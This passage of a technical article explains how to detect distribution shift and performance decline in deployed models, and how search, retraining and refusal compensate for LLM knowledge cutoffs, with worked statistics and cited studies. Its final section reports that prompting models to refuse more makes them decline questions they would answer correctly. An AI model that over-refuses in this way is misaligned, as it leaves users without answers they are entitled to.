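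A user who kept no old requests can use a public substitute, such as questions people posted on a forum before the cutoff. But the test will then detect differences between the forum and the user's customers along with any change over time. A second forum sample from the later period helps, because a change between the two forum samples cannot come from differences between the forum and the customers.

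The reference sample should usually stay fixed. If a tester compares each month only with the one before, a slow drift may never produce a monthly change large enough to detect, even if it adds up to a large change over three years. With seasonal data, a clinic that compares January with August will detect the change of season, so it would do better to compare January with the previous January. A larger reference sample also helps, but the size of the new sample limits the gain. With 500 cases in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is 0.086, and enlarging the reference sample alone cannot lower the threshold below 0.061.

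If an outside developer replaces a model with a new version, its outputs may change even when the inputs have not. Users who test for shift by comparing outputs can guard against this by keeping the old requests as well as the old answers, then running both the old and new requests through the current version.

### What the tests flag and what they miss

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. If the share of questions about the conflict rises from 10% to 10.4%, comparing two samples of 50,000 questions gives an X² of 4.4, which is significant at the 5% level. In the worked example, the model answered 95% of ordinary questions correctly and 40% of those about the conflict, so this shift would lower its accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points. A p-value measures how strong the evidence is that something changed, so one has to check separately whether the change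 does harm.

Small samples can miss real differences, especially those caused by new events. If one request in 500 concerns an event that has just happened, a sample of 500 new requests has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contains a few mentions, they may not be enough to show a difference. If a word appears k times in total across two samples of equal size, the chance that all k mentions fall in the new sample by luck is about 1 in 2ᵏ. Five mentions are needed to bring that chance below 5%, or fifteen if the tester is correcting for 1,000 words. For catching new events early, looking for individual inputs unlike anything seen before may work better than comparing whole samples. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar suggestion for shifts that affect only a tenth of the data.

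The calculations so far have also assumed that the cases are independent, which is seldom true of cases collected close together in time. When a news story breaks, thousands of people ask about it within hours, and some of them paste in the same question. If each sample of 500 requests contains only 100 distinct ones, each appearing five times, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold should be 0.192, not 0.086, and a tester who uses the lower figure will get far too many false alarms. Shuffling cases individually does not solve this, because it separates related cases, and the shuffled samples then vary less than real ones do. Shuffling whole days or whole users at a time is safer but requires data from many days or users.

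Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST's original training and test sets, which most people treat as samples from one distribution, and found a shift. Sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ after correction for the number of pixels, but the difference did not reduce the model's accuracy. The test probably found a shift because the two sets have different writers and only 48 people wrote half of the test images, so the images are far from independent.

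None of the tests described so far can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In February 2022, the questions changed along with the answers, so a test on the inputs would have detected the change. A new medical guideline may change the right answers without changing the inputs, since similar patients arrive with the same symptoms the day after it comes out. Dolin and colleagues propose running the two-sample test on inputs and right answers together, which can detect a change in the relationship between them. This again requires someone to find the right answers for a sample of the new cases.

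## How can one tell whether a change has made the model worse?

A change in the data may be harmless or even an improvement. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitored the clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. Their monitors detected an update to the scribe's underlying model. After the update, doctors less often restructured the drafts or cut redundant text, and many reported that the notes had improved.

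*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers start to ignore or switch off a monitor that raises an alarm at every change, good or bad. Telling a harmful shift from a harmless one requires measuring or estimating the model's error on the new cases.

### How many fresh answers it takes

Suppose a model was right 90% of the time when its developer tested it, and the developer wants to know whether accuracy has dropped to 85%. The direct method is to draw n recent cases at random, look up the right answers, and check whether the score is too far below 90% to be chance. For a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of cases is

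$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times 0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times 0.15}}{0.90-0.85}\right)^2\approx 252$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean and 20% lie more than 0.842 standard errors above it. With 250 cases, the developer would conclude that accuracy has fallen if the model gets 217 or fewer right.

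Smaller falls take far more cases to detect. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 cases, but a fall to 89% takes about 5,700. These counts treat the old 90% as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, the developer needs about 540 cases from each period to detect a fall to 85%.

The cases have to be a random sample of what the model now receives, because a sample of answers users complained about would make any model look bad. Dolin and colleagues suggest asking people to label the cases on which the model is least certain, which makes good use of scarce labels. But those cases are harder than average, so the model's error rate on them overstates its overall error rate, and the developer has to correct for how they were chosen.

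### Testing every day

A developer who runs this test daily will soon get a false alarm. If the model never changes and each day's sample is independent, the chance of at least one in 90 days is

$$1-0.95^{90}\approx 99\%$$

The Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by 90 and raise the daily sample from about 250 cases to about 650. It would also cover only those 90 days, and most developers don't know how long they will need to keep checking.

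Sequential tests let a developer check a model after every case, for as long as it is in use, while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the model's error rate has risen above 10%. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.944. If the error rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs, so a developer who raises the alarm at £20 has a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

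If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the money reaches £20 after roughly 250 cases on average, about as many as the single test needs. If it has fallen to 75%, it takes about 50. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) bases its monitors on this principle, which statisticians call testing by betting.

The gambler's game assumed that the old error rate was known exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, drop that assumption and let the new data keep changing. They track the running error, which is the average expected loss over all new cases so far:

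$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i,\qquad\text{alarm if } L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the old error, and ε is the rise the developer will tolerate. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the running error after t cases, built to hold at every t at once. If both bounds hold, L_t can exceed U + ε only if the running error has risen by more than ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, and the developer chooses the bounds so that their chances of being wrong add up to 5%. The right answers may arrive late or in batches.

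In one experiment, researchers gave a network trained on clean MNIST digits batches of 50 altered digits, with an alarm set for a rise in error of 10 percentage points. Several visually obvious alterations, such as blurring, did not consistently set off the alarm. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently did, although a person would probably find that change the least disruptive.

The guarantee makes a real decline harder to confirm. With 1,000 labelled old cases, U, the upper bound on the old error, was about 2.5 points above the measured error in the simulations. For a model with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, L_t, the lower bound on the new error, would have to exceed 17.5%. Confirming a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, twice the tolerated amount, would take well over 1,000 new cases.

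The running error also reacts slowly to a late change. If a model has an error rate of 10% for 300 days and 20% from then on, its running error takes another 300 days to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any test detects a change. This weakens the guarantee, because some test will eventually raise a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this in which a new gambler joins with £1 at each step and the alarm depends on the gamblers' combined money. If the threshold is £1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is in theory at least 1,000 cases, provided the sample of old cases is large. In their experiments, 30 old cases were enough.

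### Stretching a few answers

If right answers are expensive, a second model can grade many more cases, as long as people check some of its grades. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\hat R=\text{error by the grader on the unchecked cases}+\big(\text{true error}-\text{error by the grader}\big)\text{ on the checked cases}$$

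Suppose the grader marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. On 100 checked answers, it marks 11% as wrong, but 15% are actually wrong. Adding this 4-point shortfall to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 16%. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because adding the shortfall cancels the grader's average mistake.

One test of the method used a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one checked and 15 unchecked answers at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Using only the checked answers, the method raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding a grader moved the alarm to about step 500. With the best grader, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error passed the tolerated level.

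### Estimating accuracy without any new answers

Sometimes there are no new answers to check the model against, as when a bank waits months to learn whether a borrower will default. Several methods then estimate accuracy from the new inputs and the model's outputs, but each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

The simplest method estimates the model's accuracy on new cases by averaging its confidence. If a model is calibrated, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on old data often becomes overconfident on new data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes "average thresholded confidence" instead. The developer takes labelled old cases that were not used in training and sets a confidence threshold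 so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model got 10% of them wrong, and 10% had a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 18% of the new cases fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method does not need the model to be calibrated on the new data, but it assumes that the share of new cases below the same threshold still equals the error rate.

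Another method uses disagreement. The developer trains two copies of a model on the same data with different random choices, such as the order of the examples, and takes the share of new cases on which they disagree as the error rate. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) explains why this can work. Imagine many such copies, and a group of yes-or-no cases on which a share q of them answer "yes". If the copies are calibrated as a group, the right answer is also "yes" in a share q of these cases. A random copy then differs from the truth exactly as often as it differs from another random copy:

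$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as copies of a model disagree more, which is when a developer most needs the error estimate. They also point out that checking calibration requires labels. Copies trained on the same outdated text may also give the same outdated answer.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. It plots how often each of many pairs of models agrees on the new data against how often it agrees on old data. When the points form a line, the models' accuracies often follow nearly the same line, so the developer can use it to predict a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that this pattern does not hold under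 every kind of shift.

A third approach reweights the old labelled cases so that their mix resembles the new one. In the earlier example, questions about a conflict rose from 10% to 40% of the total. Each old question about the conflict therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each other question a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The weighted accuracy is 73%, which is correct if only the mix has changed. If a third of the model's correct answers to the other questions have also become wrong, the true accuracy is 54%, but the estimate is still 73%.

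Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many image and text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on the old data. Their reweighting method grouped cases by the model's confidence.

| New data | Average confidence | Reweighting | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and artwork (ImageNet categories) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
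| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 16.1 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, and an error of 0.8 points is smaller than people could achieve with most manual audits. But it was off by 18 points in the last row, where each category contained kinds of object missing from the model's training data. A war also brings new kinds of question, so a developer should trust such an estimate least after the most dramatic events.

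### Why no method works for every shift

The same unlabelled data can support very different estimates of a model's error rate. If the model in the earlier flu clinic example answers "not flu" for everyone, and 2% of patients have flu, it is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose the share of patients with both a fever and a cough then rises from 11.4% to 24%. If the cause is an epidemic, and flu causes the same symptoms as before, 20% of patients now have flu and the error rate is 20%. If instead a newspaper article has sent more people with these symptoms to the clinic, and the chance of flu for any given symptoms is unchanged, the error rate is only 3.7%. The symptoms and the model's outputs are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and prove that accuracy can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the data, determine the new right answers.

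An accuracy estimate made without new correct answers stays the same when a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose 100 people ask a model for the quickest way from Warsaw to Kyiv on 23 February 2022, and 100 more ask on 25 February, after Ukraine had closed its airspace. The model answers "fly" every time, with the same confidence. The estimate must be the same for both days, but true accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, so the estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points on one of them.

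Methods that offer guarantees without labels do so by restricting the shifts they cover. The disagreement-based monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), for example, provably detects deterioration, but only under assumptions about how the distribution changes. For people who oversee such systems, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) sensibly treats input monitoring as evidence about whether the cases are still representative, but not about whether the model is still reliable.

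### Finding who is affected

A model can become much worse for some people while its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are under 60, and its model is 90% accurate for both age groups. If accuracy rises to 97% for the younger patients and falls to 83% for the older ones, overall accuracy is still 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend marking each prediction as right or wrong and running a two-sample test on the inputs and these marks together, which can detect such a change.

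They argue more broadly that medical AI needs planned tests with known error rates instead of occasional checks by clinicians. They cite a review finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance beyond a preset tolerance, and then looking for the affected patients. This order saves labour, provided the first step includes their test on inputs and correct answers together, since a concept shift might otherwise never trigger the second step. The proposal covers predictive models but not language models.

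Singh and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT to find both the affected group and the reason. The user first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about, such as 5% of cases, and the largest acceptable rise in error. SHIFT then works in two stages:

1. It tests whether any group of at least that size has got worse by more than the limit, either because the mix of inputs within the group has changed or because the outcomes for given inputs have.
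2. If so, it tests whether a change in just one variable, or a small set of them, could account for the damage.

A search through thousands of possible groups will always find one that looks bad by chance. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it. In simulations where outcomes changed for a single group, SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of trials and MMD in 6%.

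Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict unplanned returns to hospital on 7,468 records from an academic hospital, then applied it to 6,515 from a safety-net hospital, which treats many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The number of emergency visits best explained the decline. It helped explain changes in both the inputs and the outcomes, which can mean that the definition of a variable has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. Once they corrected this, the changes in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any group.

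A second model, trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group of about half the Louisiana residents for whom accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and traced the problem to demographic variables.

SHIFT's second stage keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the test rules it out, and a test with little data rules out almost nothing. With a few hundred cases, nearly every variable could remain a possible explanation, so somebody still has to investigate them, as the researchers did with the emergency visits.

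### A changed world or a broken data feed

The hospital case was a fault in the records, and such faults can look exactly like changes in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded activity falls when subscribers listen less, and more of them then leave. It also falls when the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening history and fills in zeros, but in that case nobody is more likely to leave.

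They compared two existing ways to estimate the model's performance without new labels. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport, as they use it, assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old labels. The table gives each method's average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the leavers and most of those it flags do leave.

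| What happened | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right but is worse than doing nothing when it is wrong. Counterfactual model testing tries to reproduce both the software fault and the population shift on old, labelled records. If software logs show that matching now fails for half of the subscribers, the developer makes it fail for half of the old records too, then reweights them to resemble the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Running the model on these altered records estimates its current performance. Running it again without the fault shows how much repairing the fault would improve performance.

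On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in estimating F1 was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. The experiments assumed that the developer had correctly identified each fault. The estimates were less accurate when several faults occurred together and the developer knew of only some.

Leest and colleagues also say that measures of drift are only weakly correlated with losses in performance. They take this from earlier studies, and their own evidence is a single illustrative case that follows the subscription model for 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, matching failed for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how payment methods were coded did more damage. In week 12, restoring an outdated record of listening activity would have lowered F1. The case shows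 that the fault that raises the largest alarm is not always the most urgent to repair, but one case with simulated faults cannot show how often this happens.

In week 8, performance dropped sharply but the method's estimate did not. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, and the researchers could not establish why. No fault in the records had caused the drop, and reweighting did not reproduce it. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have learned of the drop more than a month later.

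### From the finding to the repair

Different causes call for different repairs, and a few checks can usually separate them.

| What changed | What the checks show | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Accuracy on each kind of case is the same, but difficult kinds are more common | Training that gives those kinds more weight |
| Outcome rates | Cases with a given outcome look as they did before, but some outcomes are more common | Adjusting the model's probabilities to the new rates |
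| Truth | The same inputs now have different right answers | Current facts or newly labelled examples |
| Data feed | The model's inputs no longer match the original records | Repairing the feed |

For a language model, the most informative check is to look up today's answers to a sample of questions from the developer's first test and score the model against them. Because the questions are the same, any fall in the score comes from correct answers that have changed. If the model scores even lower on today's questions, the further fall comes from the change in the mix of questions.

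Some monitors automate part of this diagnosis. *WATCH* (2025) describes one that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. When a shift is harmful, it distinguishes whether the correct answers for given inputs have changed or the inputs have become too unlike the training data to adapt to. There may be more than one cause, as in the Louisiana case, where both the inputs and the outcomes had changed.

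It makes sense to check the data feed first, since comparing a few dozen inputs with the original records takes little work and needs no new labels. Retraining before this check can fit the model to faulty data. If the safety-net hospital had retrained its model on the wrongly extracted emergency visits, accuracy might well have recovered, then fallen again when somebody corrected the extraction.

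## Do search and retraining make up for a past cutoff?

When the right answers change, a model needs new facts or has to stop answering. The quickest way to supply new facts is retrieval, in which software searches for documents when a question is asked and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so what the model searches for and how much it relies on the documents it finds still depend on its older training.

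### What search added in 2023

Vu and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4 knew little about events after 2021, also tested a simple form of retrieval. They typed each test question into Google unchanged, sorted the results from oldest to newest, and put ten of them (five for GPT-3.5) in the prompt with worked examples.

The table gives accuracy on 26 April 2023 under strict marking, where any false or outdated detail makes an answer wrong. Fast-changing facts, such as Brad Pitt's latest film, usually change within a year, and slow-changing ones, such as the number of models Tesla sells, change over several years. If a question has a false premise, the answer must correct it. For example, one question asked in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, when he had missed the tournament because of his vaccination status.

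| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with search | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with search | Google's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | 4.0% | 46.4% | 12.0% | 59.2% | 32.0% |
| Slow-changing | 15.2% | 60.8% | 4.0% | 77.6% | 46.4% |
| Never-changing | 58.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% | 94.4% | 68.3% |
| False premise | 25.8% | 36.3% | 33.9% | 71.0% | 11.3% |

Search raised GPT-4's overall accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6%, but not all of that gain came from new knowledge. GPT-4 often began an answer by mentioning its September 2021 cutoff, and under strict marking, such answers counted as correct only if the fact had clearly not changed. Under looser marking, based only on the main answer, the gain was 31 points instead of 47. Accuracy was also higher with more search results, at 61.4% with one and 77.6% with fifteen.

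### Where newer systems stand

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in six languages. One example was which city would host the next Ukraine–Russia peace talks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

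The multiple-choice format inflates these systems' scores. Without search, models still scored between 51% and 61%, although random guessing among five options would give 20%. When one day's questions were asked without the options, scores fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) mainly tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. On open questions, it was right 23.3% of the time from memory and 93.5% with its own web search, not counting questions it declined. Search therefore makes up for most of the missing knowledge on short factual questions, but about one in fifteen of Luna's answers with search was still wrong. Larger models may do better.

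Search helps only if the system decides to search, writes a useful query, picks good pages and relies on them over what it learned in training. Even if each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, all four succeed only about 89% of the time.

### Deciding whether to search

Vu and colleagues searched for every question. Today's chatbots usually decide case by case, because searching takes time and computing power.

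On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it that morning. As the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) recounts in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded. Perplexity, which advertises answers from the live web, also denied it and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. WIRED had used the free, default version of each service, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

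WIRED called ChatGPT's first answer expected behaviour because the underlying model had a training cutoff of September 2024. Two days later, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches.

That is probably right, though two more days of coverage may also have made the search results clearer. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot both got the question right on the first morning, so usable reports were evidently online by then. Perplexity's explanation also points to how its system handled the question. A spokesman said the system had flagged the query as "likely fraud", which led it to spend less computing power on the answer.

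Models are more reliable at deciding to search in ordinary cases, but they still miss some. Kale, cited by Walters and colleagues, found that four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. The hardest cases are probably questions that give no sign of needing a search, such as one about the quickest way from Warsaw to Kyiv, whereas a question about Maduro's capture at least mentions an extraordinary event.

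### Queries and pages

A search can also go wrong because of its wording. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The prompt gave the date, which models can otherwise get wrong. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own site, with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim, citing the company, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A query that contains the old answer is likely to find old pages that support it, and a search for "PayPal CEO" might have done better.

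So current systems still sometimes affirm an outdated fact with search switched on. This case differs somewhat from the Maduro failure because Luna did search, and the change was five months old rather than a few hours old. The high scores on same-day BBC news suggest that flat denials of major events are now uncommon, but multiple-choice questions about a news event do not measure how often a chatbot would deny that it happened.

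Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of errors to retrieving the wrong source or failing to retrieve the relevant content. When a model found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often gave different details from the Hindi article the question was based on. BBC articles are unusually easy to find, so a chatbot would probably do worse on news that only a small local paper had covered.

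Models often read only the snippets, the few lines of each page that a search engine displays. Luna did so in 53.6% of its searches. In a controlled version of the test, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same ten search results for each question. Answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. For the downloadable models on sports questions, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

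Some of that gap may arise because weaker models skip the pages more often. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate, opened no page in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for the much stronger gpt-oss-120b. But another experiment suggests that reading the page does help. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among the results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the right page in its prompt, it endorsed none of the claims.

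### When the page and the memory disagree

The same change helped Qwen3-8B less. It endorsed 16 of 49 outdated claims when it had to search and still endorsed 8 of 49 with the correct page in its prompt.

To see why, Walters and colleagues looked inside three models as they answered questions about footballers who had changed clubs. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word ranks highest at each layer. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, the new club rose above the old one in the upper layers and stayed there. When it failed, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old one rose above it in the final layers. The same thing happened in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club ranked higher from the start.

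The page had evidently influenced these models even when they gave the old answer. Memory may not be the only reason they gave it, because each prompt also contained a list of facts about the player that named the old club. The analysis was also observational, since the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer would change.

Models read the question before the pages they retrieve, so one simple fix was to repeat the whole prompt after each page. This corrected 41 of 157 failures on a task in which the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts.

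### Telling recent news from false premises

Without search, a model can fail to distinguish last week's real events from invented ones, because its training data contains neither. A developer who makes the model less likely to accept surprising claims may therefore make it deny more real news.

Vu and colleagues saw this trade-off in 2023 when they added an instruction to check whether each question had a valid premise. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 with search rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on false-premise questions but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on valid ones. GPT-4 gained 6 points on false-premise questions and lost only 3 on valid ones.

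Newer chatbots make the opposite error from ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture: they accept false details as true. When Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in questions about real news, models' scores fell from 88%–96% to 19%–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Spotting a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The model that spotted the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy to one that spotted 59% but was better at finding the right source.

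Sometimes the false story is on the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of six chatbots, run with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The 30 questions concerned false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December 2025. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

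NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. With only 30 questions, this is weak evidence about Claude in particular, but any system that takes its facts from the web will do worse where most of the pages are wrong.

### Full retraining and continued training

Retraining changes the model's parameters. In full retraining, a developer collects a new snapshot of text and trains a model on it from scratch. The new model can use recent facts without looking them up and recognize new names in a question. But its knowledge stops at the new cutoff, which is already months old on release, and the model may still mix old answers with new ones.

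Continued training is cheaper because the developer starts from the existing parameters and trains only on text that has appeared since the cutoff. But the model can lose older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on the new text. The same parameters also store older facts and skills, and if the new text seldom requires those, the loss doesn't reflect the damage.

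One remedy is replay, which mixes a share ρ of old text into the new. The developer then minimizes

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\rho\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters and the two L's are the average losses on new and old text. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

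Here F_i estimates how much the old performance depends on parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both remedies protect old knowledge whether or not it is still true. Replaying text from 2021 helps a model retain the history of Ukraine, but it also reinforces the outdated claim that people can fly to Kyiv. To keep the history without the outdated claim, a developer has to filter the old text or label it with dates. Date labels helped only modestly in Dhingra and colleagues' experiment.

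### Trying to predict a future model's parameters

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, measured how much regular updates help. They trained one model on news from January 2012 and did not update it, while they trained another further every month. The gap between the two models widened over time. On a news summarization task, the outdated model's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated model's.

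Even a monthly update is always slightly behind, so they also asked whether a developer could do better than the latest model using only past data. Each month's training leaves a new set of parameters, and these might follow a trend. If θ_t is this month's set and θ_{t−1} last month's, the simplest extrapolation is

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

A parameter that was 2.0 in January and 2.3 in February would become 2.6 for March if α were 1. The researchers also tried averaging past sets of parameters, which would give 2.15, and "downscaling", which multiplies the latest set by a number below 1 to make the model less confident. They chose settings such as α by checking which values would have worked best for the month that had just ended.

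They tested these methods on predicting and summarizing news, tagging news stories, sorting scientific papers, classifying land use from satellite images, and judging gender from decades of American school yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat the latest model. Averaging usually made results worse, probably because the older parameters fit earlier conditions. Downscaling lowered perplexity on the two tasks that generated text but did poorly on the other four.

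Extrapolation did worse than the latest model throughout. To check whether a bad choice of α was the reason, the researchers picked α using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so last month's trend was a poor guide even to the direction of the next change.

Madaan and colleagues also compared two ways of updating a model each month. One continued training from the previous month's parameters, and the other started again from the same general-purpose model and trained it on the latest month alone. The first method predicted later text better. This favours continued training, although the continued model had also seen more news in total. The models were small, with at most 770 million parameters. The tests used only later text, so they do not show how much older knowledge each update erased.

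### Declining to answer

If a developer can neither update a model nor give it search, the model can still decline questions beyond its knowledge. This works only if it declines the right ones. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure this with a "refusal index". Let r_i be the probability that a model refuses question i, and w_i the probability that it would get the question wrong if it had to answer. The index is the correlation between the two rankings:

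$$\text{RI}=\operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(r_i),\,\operatorname{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

The researchers estimate the index in two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second it must answer the ones it refused. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, then gets 30 of the other 40 wrong when forced to answer. Its refusals are better than random because its error rate is 75% on the questions it refused and 50% on the rest. Under the researchers' statistical model, the index in this example is about 0.38.

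Five freely downloadable models averaged 0.48 on questions about facts from Wikipedia, so their refusals were informative but far from reliable. Across the 16 models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, more accurate models were only slightly better at refusing the right questions. The two Claude models did best. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may be better.

Prompting models to refuse more often raised their accuracy on the questions they still answered, but barely changed the index. The models became more willing to refuse in general but no better at telling which answers were wrong, so they also refused questions they would have answered correctly. GPT-4 did the same when Wang and colleagues gave it "I don't know" as an option.

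Refusals were also less accurate when the prompt contained a document that lacked the answer (an index of 0.32) or documents that contradicted one another (0.24). A failed search often returns documents like these, so adding search can make refusal a less reliable safeguard.

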